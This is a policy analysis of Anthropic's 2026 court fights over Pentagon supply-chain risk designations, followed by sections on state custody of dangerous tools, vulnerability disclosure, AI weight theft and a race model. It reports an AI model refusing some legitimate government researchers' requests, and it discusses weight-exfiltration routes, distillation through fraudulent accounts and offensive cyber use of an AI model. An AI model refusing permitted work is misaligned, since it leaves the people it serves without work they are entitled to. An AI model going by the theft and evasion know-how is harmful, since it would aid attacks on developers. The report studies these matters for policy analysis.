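Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two laws at issue have different routes of appeal. The older law, from 2010, is section 3252 of the federal code's title on the armed forces, and the company could challenge its use in an ordinary federal court in California. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that a company excluded under the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington.

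The California case moved faster. On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that suspended the president's directive, Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, and the designation under section 3252. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. The case didn't need a trial because the two sides agreed on the important facts.

Her main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin didn't believe this. The two limits had been in the contract for two years, during which officials praised the company and gave it security clearances. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public, and in both the posts and the memo, officials complained about Anthropic's public statements.

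She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. Section 3252 defines it as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Congress was worried about things like malicious code hidden in foreign components. Openly insisting on a contract term is quite different, Lin wrote, even if the supplier is being stubborn.

By then, the government had changed its account of the danger. In March, Michael had warned in a sworn statement that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no way to do this, the government stopped making the claim and argued instead that the company might slip something harmful into a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new version before use and decides when to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model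 whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

The Pentagon had also followed a poor process. Its rules require its top intelligence official to assess the risk, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The law also requires the secretary to consider milder measures, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered the obvious one, which was to stop buying from Anthropic. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government's lawyers admitted that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic.

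Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had no power at all to tell agencies to stop using its products. Lin also said that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked and could end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Her ruling protected the company from punishment but did not give it a right to supply the military on its own terms.

### Can a company be both essential and a threat?

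Hegseth's two threats on 24 February became part of the evidence against him. To use the Defense Production Act, he would have had to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, but three days later he called it a danger to it. Lin concluded that the government could not sincerely have believed that Anthropic was a saboteur.

Lin's argument isn't conclusive, because a country can depend on a supplier it has good reason to distrust, and the dependence makes the distrust more serious. The argument is stronger if it is about the remedies. An official who thought Anthropic might poison its models would want Claude off military networks quickly. The Defense Production Act would have kept it there, supplied by a company that was being forced to cooperate and had good reason to be angry.

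The government's other behaviour supports the same conclusion. It planned to continue using Claude for up to six months, kept negotiating, and in April was discussing new joint work with the company.

The government's position can be made more coherent than it is in Michael's memo. A tool can be extremely useful and still be liable to refuse an instruction at a bad moment. Someone who believed this about Claude might reasonably want it without restrictions or not at all, which would make the two threats consistent. This view would explain why the Pentagon wanted Claude out of its own systems, though not why a boot-maker should stop using it. The court in Washington accepted something close to this view.

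### The Washington case

On 8 April a panel of three appeals judges refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while the case went on. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) describes Anthropic's refusal as the reason for the designation. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against courts managing how the Pentagon gets important AI during a war, and thought the balance favoured the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. For the next few months, one designation was suspended and the other was in force, although both were based on the same facts.

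At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges focused on how unpredictable AI models are. Judge Gregory Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, harshly criticized Hegseth's decision.

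The judges split the same way on 25 September, when the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned roughly as follows.

1. The secretary's finding only has to be reasonable, and where the 2018 Act is ambiguous, courts should read it in the government's favour because national security is at stake.
2. The Act covers risks from "any person", whereas section 3252 covers risks from an adversary. The supplier therefore doesn't need to have bad intentions.
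3. Anthropic decides how to train Claude, and the training could make the model refuse a military task even though the company can't touch it after delivery. A refusal during an operation could cost lives.
4. The Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, so it wasn't retaliating against the company's public campaigning on AI safety.
5. The Pentagon skipped steps that the Act requires before it excludes a supplier, but the result would have been the same if it had followed them.

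Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) sets out the first three points, and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* covers the last two. Henderson dissented because she read the 2018 Act as requiring malicious intent, as section 3252 does.

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
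|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Bad intentions needed? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Skipped procedures | Serious enough to matter | Harmless |
| Result | Designation struck down, 27 August | Designation upheld, 25 September |

The first two rows are about different laws, so both courts could be right. The next two are harder to reconcile, because the courts looked at the same officials, the same week and largely the same documents, but disagreed about why the government acted and whether its shortcuts mattered.

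The majority's evidence that Claude might refuse orders was fairly weak. In 2025 Claude declined some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The majority also relied on a report that Anthropic had objected to a military operation. According to the California record, an unnamed executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's role in the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

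Nearly all chatbots sometimes refuse requests, because all the large AI companies train them to. If a possible refusal is enough to justify a designation, the Pentagon could designate almost any AI company. It chose Anthropic, the one that had argued with it in public. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* notes that the ruling could allow a law associated with hostile suppliers to be used against American companies whose restrictions get in the military's way.

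The majority could answer that a company which openly wants to limit what the military does has more reason to train those limits into its next model than one that has promised not to interfere. This seems to be the strongest argument for treating Anthropic differently, and it doesn't depend on Anthropic acting in bad faith.

### What the rulings left in place

Anthropic's win in California did not get it back into Pentagon contracts. The government needed to win only once to keep the company out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

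Under the two rulings, the president's order to all agencies and the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic remain blocked, but the Pentagon can still keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts, including subcontractors' work. According to Mondaq, a contractor has to remove Claude only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells it to in writing. The Pentagon had set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all activities involving Anthropic.

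On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no question of wide significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

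The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to base a forecast on, especially when Morse chose them because the court had reversed the rulings.

### The case for the Pentagon

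Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The accusation was exaggerated, but there is a serious argument behind it.

In a democracy, voters choose the people who command the armed forces and can remove them, but they have no such power over Amodei. Congress can forbid autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and where it hasn't, the decision belongs to the president and the officers who answer to him. A company that writes its own prohibitions into a contract is therefore making a small part of military policy.

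A supplier's contract restrictions could also matter in a battle. If a ship's defences ran on Claude and forty drones approached faster than the crew could approve each shot, the contract would forbid the ship from firing automatically, even though the law allows it. Michael says that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A captain with only seconds to respond couldn't do that. If five suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, planners would have to keep track of what each supplier's software may do, and an enemy who learned the lists could exploit them.

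Ben Thompson's comparison with nuclear weapons, which came out of this dispute, is an extreme version of the same argument.

### The case for Anthropic

A seller's refusal is a weak veto when the buyer can go to a competitor. Anthropic declined to supply Claude for autonomous weapons, but it never claimed a right to stop the Pentagon from building them, and it offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

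Anthropic also knows things about Claude that officers don't, such as how it tends to fail. When it warns about those failures, it is describing its product, as a ladder manufacturer does by stating a weight limit, rather than making policy. This is a good argument for the limit on autonomous weapons but a weaker one for the limit on surveillance, where Anthropic's objection was mostly moral and legal and an elected government has a much stronger claim to the last word.

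Someone can believe that the Pentagon was entitled to insist on all lawful uses and still think its punishment should have stopped at taking its business elsewhere. If officials can also threaten a company's other customers, the company is free to refuse only when it can afford to lose those customers. This would affect even companies that never get into a dispute. Seventeen former national security officials made this argument to the appeals court in October. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they warned that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation. Many of them served in Democratic administrations, and some in Republican ones.

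The two sides' arguments conflict less than their insults suggest. The Pentagon can decide what the military does, and a company can decide what it sells, as long as the Pentagon can buy from someone else. If one company had a model that the military badly needed and nobody else could match, its refusal to sell would be a veto over what the military does, and the Pentagon would have a much stronger case for using the Defense Production Act. So who should decide depends partly on how far ahead the leading company is, which can change in a few months.

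### Who decides on a release?

On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at cybersecurity. It didn't release Mythos to the public at first, but provided it for defensive work on software through an initiative called Project Glasswing. It briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model, and later gave government partners access. Ten days after the announcement, Amodei was at the White House discussing how the company and the government could work together. News outlets soon reported that several agencies were preparing to use Mythos or already using it.

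Officials learned about Mythos early because Anthropic told them. The company chose the date, the purpose and the first users. The government had just tried to drive Anthropic out of federal business, but it wanted the company's newest product even while the lawsuit over the old one continued. This is some evidence that a technical lead gives a company more bargaining power than a contract clause does.

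The June 2026 executive order made this kind of early access more regular through its voluntary 30-day channel. The order may still have some force in practice, because a company that wants government contracts, or wants to avoid Anthropic's experience, has a good reason to take part.

In the same month, the government went further and ordered a restriction on another Anthropic model, Fable 5, although its legal authority to do so was unclear. American officials have no licensing power like China's, so to hold back a release they have to persuade the company or rely on a law written for another purpose. The dispute over military use led to two long judgments because Anthropic fought the government in court. If a company quietly agrees to delay a model, no court decides whether the government had the power to require it.

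### Who decided in practice?

Controlling an AI company means controlling several different decisions, and in 2026 the US government and Anthropic each controlled some of them. The government had the most power as a buyer, because it could choose its suppliers and, after the Washington ruling, make its contractors follow those choices. It had much less say over what Anthropic built, and excluding the company further reduced its influence as a customer. If control requires making half the important decisions, the government never controlled Anthropic during the dispute.

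| Decision | Who decided in practice | Limits on that power |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | Anthropic | The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act but didn't |
| When to release a model | Anthropic for Mythos; the government restricted Fable 5 | Early government access is voluntary, and the authority for the Fable 5 restriction was unclear |
| What the military may do with AI | The Pentagon, using suppliers that accept its terms | It couldn't get Anthropic to drop the two limits on Claude |
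| Who has access to the models | Anthropic for the first users of Mythos; the Pentagon for its own staff and contractors | A court blocked the wider ban on federal agencies and on contractors' private business |

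## Does state custody keep dangerous tools from spreading or being misused?

Some people want governments to hold the most dangerous AI models because they expect governments to guard them better than companies would. *State custody* here means a government holds all or nearly all copies of a tool and decides who may use it. Governments have had custody of nuclear warheads, hacking tools and deadly germs for decades, with very mixed results.

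### The case for custody

Every extra holder of a tool is another place it can leak from. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 2 per cent chance of leaking its copy in a given year, independently of the others. With 50 holders, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent. With 120 holders, it is 91 per cent.

In spring 2026, around 50 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company planned to add roughly 70 more. The White House refused, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials objected because Mythos can exploit software flaws as well as find them, and because they thought Anthropic was short of computing power. But the refusal also kept those 70 organisations from using Mythos to find holes in their own software, so restricting access isn't safer in every respect.

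A state can also supply the strict vetting and physical defences that Aschenbrenner thinks companies lack, and it can threaten very long prison sentences. An American who passes on nuclear weapons data to harm the United States can get life in prison, while someone who steals a company's secrets for a foreign government can get up to 15 years.

States can sign treaties to restrict a technology, and a government can keep such a promise more easily if it controls that technology. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and its inspections probably helped limit the spread, along with American pressure on allies and the difficulty of making fissile material.

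State custody has sometimes failed badly even with nuclear technology. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from his job with a Dutch contractor and went home to Pakistan, where the state put him in charge of a laboratory. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### Which technologies can a state guard?

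Greg Allen and Taniel Chan compared nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), a Harvard study for the US intelligence agencies' research arm. They looked at each technology's destructive potential, cost, complexity and civilian use, and at how easily a government could monitor it. They thought AI could be cheap and simple to use, with many civilian uses and little for an inspector to see, which made it more like cyber and biological technology than nuclear weapons.

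The table summarizes the comparison. AI has two rows because training a frontier model has become extremely expensive since 2017, while running a copy has not.

| Technology | Cost | Complexity | Civilian use | Ease of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Very high | Mainly power stations | Fairly easy, because enrichment plants and tests are hard to hide |
| Military aerospace | High | High | Large | Fairly easy, because aircraft and rockets have to fly |
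| Cyber weapons | Low | Varies | Very large | Very hard |
| Biological weapons | Fairly low and falling | Moderate and falling | Very large | Very hard |
| Training a frontier AI model | Very high | High | Very large | Moderate, because of the chips and electricity |
| Running a copied AI model | Low | Low | Very large | Very hard |

A state could therefore plausibly control who trains frontier models, for much the same reasons that it can control who enriches uranium. Stolen model weights are harder to contain, because a thief can copy them without removing the original and then make as many more copies as they like. A thief who steals enough uranium for one bomb cannot multiply it, and the guards can count what is missing.

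Allen and Chan thought the US government had three aims in managing such technologies: to stay ahead of rivals, encourage peaceful use and prevent catastrophes. In cyber security these aims conflict directly.

### Should an agency report the flaws it finds?

A *zero-day vulnerability* is a software flaw that its maker doesn't know about, and so has had zero days to fix. Suppose the NSA finds one in a program that both a foreign ministry and American hospitals use. If the agency tells the maker, everyone gets the fix, including the ministry. If the agency says nothing, it can read the ministry's files, but the hospitals remain vulnerable to anyone else who finds the same flaw.

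The US government decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules it published in November 2017.

1. An agency that learns of a zero-day submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either telling the maker or keeping the flaw secret.
2. The secretariat informs the other agencies within one working day, and they have five working days to object.
3. Agencies that disagree get seven working days to settle the matter. If they can't, a board votes. Its members include the CIA and the Pentagon, and also departments such as Commerce, the Treasury and Homeland Security.
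4. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council.
5. If the answer is disclosure, the government tries to tell the maker within seven working days. If the answer is secrecy, the board looks at the flaw again after a year.

The board is supposed to consider how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do with it, and how useful it is to spies and police. The rules don't assign weights to these factors. They also let agencies withhold flaws from the review if they obtained them under a confidentiality agreement, so a company that sells zero-days can keep them out of the process by adding a confidentiality clause to the contract.

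Outsiders can't easily tell whether the process works. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say whether it had used them first. According to the first official count made public, which the journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had kept secret in earlier years. The count doesn't include how many flaws the government kept secret that year.

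### EternalBlue

The worst known failure of this kind of secrecy involved EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw it exploited. Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers got hold of a collection of the agency's tools, though nobody has publicly established how.

The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft after realising it had lost EternalBlue, and Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later, and others soon built it into two of the most destructive cyberattacks on record.

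| | WannaCry, May 2017 | NotPetya, June 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit, according to the US and UK governments | North Korea | Russian military |
| Apparent purpose | Ransom | Destroying data in Ukraine |
| Reach | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries | Ukraine, then multinational firms such as Maersk and Merck |
| Damage | About $4 billion by one common estimate, and some 19,000 cancelled hospital appointments in England | About $10 billion, according to a White House estimate |

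The NSA doesn't deserve all the blame. Organisations had two months to install Microsoft's fix before WannaCry, but many didn't. NotPetya could also spread by stealing passwords, so it would have done some damage without the flaw. But if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, far fewer computers would still have had it in 2017.

Using a secret tool can also let others copy it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of the NSA's tools since March 2016, a year before the leak. Symantec suspected that the group had copied the tools after they were used in an attack on its own side.

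The CIA lost a large part of its own collection of hacking tools at about the same time, and WikiLeaks began publishing them in March 2017. An internal CIA report found that the people who built the tools had shared administrator passwords and had no effective controls on removable drives. It also said that if the thief had given the files to a foreign state instead of publishing them, the agency might still not know they were gone.

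### How often does somebody else find the same flaw?

Keeping a flaw secret does little harm if nobody else ever finds it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied how often outsiders find such flaws in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), using more than 200 zero-days that a private group had collected over 14 years. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, outsiders found and published 5.7 per cent of the flaws within a year and less than 1 per cent within 90 days. The average working life of a flaw was 6.9 years.

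An agency that keeps a flaw for its average life therefore runs this risk that somebody else will find it:

1 − (1 − 0.057)^6.9 ≈ 0.33

This is about one in three. The real collection did slightly worse, with 40 per cent of the flaws becoming public at some point in the 14 years. The Intercept (2017) reports that about a quarter of the flaws lasted a decade or longer and another quarter less than 18 months, and that the researchers found no pattern that an agency could use to predict which would last. Severe flaws did not get fixed sooner than minor ones.

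The risk looks worse for a whole stockpile. An agency that holds 50 flaws should expect to lose about three a year and has a 95 per cent chance of losing at least one.

Ablon and Bogart took their figures as a sign that prompt disclosure protects people less than its supporters hope. That is reasonable if the figures are right, but the figures probably understate how often others find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw as found by others only if it became public. A Chinese or Russian agency that found one would keep it secret for the same reasons the NSA does, so its discovery would not be counted. The collection was also small and may not have been typical.

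Other estimates differ a lot. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records of flaws in browsers and phones to put the rediscovery rate at 15 to 20 per cent a year. The head of a firm that sells zero-days told Motherboard, in *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, that in his experience they lasted about a year on average. Ablon herself warns, in slides for Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), that the rate depends heavily on the length of time studied.

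### What happens when AI does the searching?

All these estimates come from a time when people did most of the searching. In 2026 Mythos found thousands of zero-days in the major operating systems and browsers, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, according to The Next Web (2026). Because human experts had missed that flaw for so long, it would have seemed an excellent one to keep secret. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* reports that Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June.

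Rival models will probably find many of the same flaws. More than 100 security experts wrote to the government in June that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at this work but "not uniquely good". Nobody has yet measured the new rate of rediscovery, so the last two rows below are only illustrations.

| Chance that others find a flaw in one year | Over three years | Over 6.9 years |
|---|---|---|
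| 5.7% (RAND) | 16% | 33% |
| 20% | 49% | 79% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% |

If the chance that somebody else finds a flaw is 50 per cent a year, keeping it secret for years makes no sense, but using it quickly might still be worthwhile. The chance that somebody else finds it in the first month would be 5.6 per cent, almost exactly what RAND found for a whole year. An agency with a fast model could use each flaw for a month, report it and move on to the next. That would be better for the public than keeping a flaw secret for five years, and much better than never disclosing it, but the existing process isn't designed for it. A yearly review comes far too late, and a board that settled 20 cases at each meeting would need 500 meetings to review 10,000 flaws.

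Disclosing a flaw also won't protect people as quickly as the arithmetic suggests, because the maker still has to write a fix and everyone has to install it. WannaCry showed how slow that can be. For a while, AI may find flaws faster than hospitals can fix them.

### The NSA and Mythos

The NSA got Anthropic's Mythos model while its parent department, the Pentagon, was telling judges that the company's products were a danger. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the arrangement on 19 April, citing two unnamed sources. It was unclear then what the agency was doing with the model.

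Two days later, Axios reported that CISA, the civilian agency that helps protect American banks and power stations from hackers, did not have Mythos. For a time, then, the agency that breaks into foreign networks had a model that CISA lacked. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, but it is unclear from public accounts why CISA was left out.

By early June the Financial Times had reported that the NSA used Mythos for offensive operations. Anthropic had sent about half a dozen engineers to help the agency adapt it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. One person close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into Chinese and Iranian networks. It wasn't clear whether the NSA had used it in live operations or only to prepare for them, and the agency would neither confirm nor deny the story.

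There was defensive work too. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the head of the NSA, Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". An unnamed official later gave the Associated Press a milder account, carried in KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said the model had identified certain flaws within hours during an authorised test, but that this didn't mean it had exploited them in that time. The official's version seems more likely, since Warner was repeating what he had been told. Outsiders can't check either version because the systems are classified.

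The government then cut off part of its own access. The June order restricting Fable 5 also covered Mythos 5 and required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic said that to comply, it had to disable both for every customer. Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 as a result, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), though the agency may have kept earlier versions. The security experts who wrote to the government wanted it to lift the order because it took good tools away from defenders while hostile states kept improving theirs.

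In mid-July the Air Force told major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by 1 September, but less than a month later it told them to ignore that instruction for now. Vanguardia's *EU busca el dominio de la IA militar* reports that senior NSA officials had argued they would find it much harder to repair the Pentagon's own systems without Anthropic's Mythos. The NSA was also testing whether Mythos could get into heavily protected foreign networks. A recently departed official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

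The NSA did not keep Mythos unused after getting it. It wanted the model for both attack and defence, which are the agency's job. People who favour state custody as a way to keep a dangerous tool unused need to explain why an intelligence agency or an army would choose not to use it. Nuclear weapons are a poor precedent for such restraint, because using one is an unmistakable act of war, while a computer break-in may go unnoticed for years.

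Custody of a model like Mythos may also not last long. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* puts the best open models less than a year behind the frontier.

### Anthrax from two military laboratories

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, so it could not easily admit where the spores came from. Officials blamed bad meat. The KGB took away hospital records, but two local pathologists secretly kept tissue samples.

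Soviet officials kept to this story for more than a decade. Soviet doctors presented it in the United States in 1988, and some American scientists found it plausible. President Boris Yeltsin conceded in 1992 that the military was responsible. In 1994 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

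Concealment did harm at the time because doctors had to treat an illness without knowing how patients had caught it, while officials investigated the wrong source. It also protected the weapons programme, which grew during the 1980s, and the convention had no inspectors to investigate. But the Soviet government hid civilian accidents as well, so one can't tell from Sverdlovsk what military custody does in a more open country.

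In 2001, someone in the United States posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. In 2008 it named Bruce Ivins, the scientist in charge of the flask, as the sole culprit. Ivins had killed himself shortly before, so no jury heard the evidence, and in 2011 a National Research Council panel said the science alone could not prove where the spores came from. The FBI had earlier spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million.

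If the FBI was right about Ivins, guards and fences could not have stopped him, because he was authorised to be in the building. He had even helped the FBI analyse the letters. A panel of psychiatrists later concluded that his medical history should have disqualified him, but the Army had never reviewed it properly. A state can limit access to a few dozen people and watch them closely, but it still has to give someone access to do the work.

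The two cases differ in how many outsiders could ask questions. Fort Detrick belonged to the Army, but the FBI, the newspapers and the scientists who criticised the FBI's methods did not. In Sverdlovsk, the organisations that knew what had happened also decided who else could find out.

A classified AI laboratory would fall somewhere between the two. An employee who told a journalist about an accident would risk prison, and independent researchers couldn't test the model. Members of the congressional intelligence committees could ask questions, as Warner did, but could say very little in public about the answers. Companies also keep many secrets, but their staff can resign and talk about some of them, and their customers notice when the product goes wrong.

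### Can companies protect their weights?

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND described 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware before delivery, and proposed five levels of security. The middle level should stop most criminal gangs. The highest should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which might involve 1,000 experts and a budget of $1 billion. They judged that no company could reach the highest level at the time, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

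AI models are hard to secure partly because companies have to let people use them. A warhead can sit in a bunker, but a popular chatbot runs on thousands of machines in several data centres, all connected to the internet. One fairly simple defence is to limit the speed of outgoing connections. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a thief could send out in 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second. At a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take 28 hours, which might give someone time to notice it.

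There seems to be no confirmed public case of a state stealing the weights of a leading closed model. This is only mildly reassuring, given what the CIA said about its own missing files. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, but they leaked, and within about a week anyone could download them. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets to benefit China, but the files he took were about chips and data centres.

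Most of the recent evidence is about copying a model through ordinary customer access. In *distillation*, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The copy is usually weaker than the original but costs much less than building a model from scratch. Anthropic says the Chinese company Moonshot sent it almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to The Korea Times' *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026). Each account averaged fewer than six requests per day, which is what an ordinary customer might send. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of something similar.

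Guarding a model's weights does not prevent this, because nobody touches them. A state could prevent it by closing the model to the public, but then everyone else would lose the product too.

Companies have been careless with access in other ways. In April 2026, people gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model through an outside contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an incident database entry with a machine-written summary. A company that thinks its model is too dangerous to release should be able to keep track of its contractors. But government agencies have had trouble with contractors too, including Edward Snowden, the NSA's best-known leaker.

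### Help without possession

RAND's finding supports the conclusion that companies need the state's help. It does not support the broader claim, often based on it, that the state should take charge of frontier models. Intelligence agencies can warn a company that a foreign service is targeting one of its engineers. They can also try to break into its data centre and report how they did it, help vet its staff, and set security standards that every frontier company has to meet. The government can do all of this without having its own copy of the weights or deciding what the model is for.

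If the government takes a copy of a model while the developer keeps its own, there is one more place to steal it from and one more organisation that wants to use it. The case for state custody is strongest when the government takes the only copy, because fewer organisations then hold the model. This would suit a model too dangerous for anyone to sell, kept offline with a few dozen staff. A company would have little reason to pay for that arrangement, since it would earn nothing from the model. A model that millions of people use every day is hard to protect because it runs on thousands of connected machines, and state ownership wouldn't change that.

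Government help with security carries a risk because the American agency with the most expertise is the NSA. An agency that tests a company's defences learns exactly where they are weak, and the NSA has kept flaws to itself before. Someone running an AI company might reasonably prefer help from CISA, which doesn't spy on anyone, although in April 2026 CISA, unlike the NSA, didn't have Mythos.

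## Would a single state project make AI safer or more dangerous?

If a government merged its country's AI companies into one state-run project, the companies would stop racing one another, and the project could slow down for safety tests without losing customers to a competitor. But a foreign government might start a project of its own, and whoever ran the merged project would control the most powerful AI in the country.

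### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses five quantities to model a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, in which each team can go faster by skimping on safety.

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
- *µ* sets how much capability matters. When it is large, skill mostly decides the race, and when it is small, cutting corners does.
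- *s* is the safety level that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is the enmity between teams. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works.

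Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. The teams all face the same choice, so they choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The price is a slightly higher risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams therefore keep cutting corners until the gain and the price are equal:

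s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

(If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.) When *µ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the safety level falls to 1/5 and the risk rises to 80 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* still at 1, the formulas give these risks.

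| What each team knows | Enmity | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is safer with fewer teams and less enmity between them. It is more dangerous when teams know about their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. Secrecy might therefore make the race safer, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that it also makes it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement.

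Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it slightly safer when skill matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. The winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

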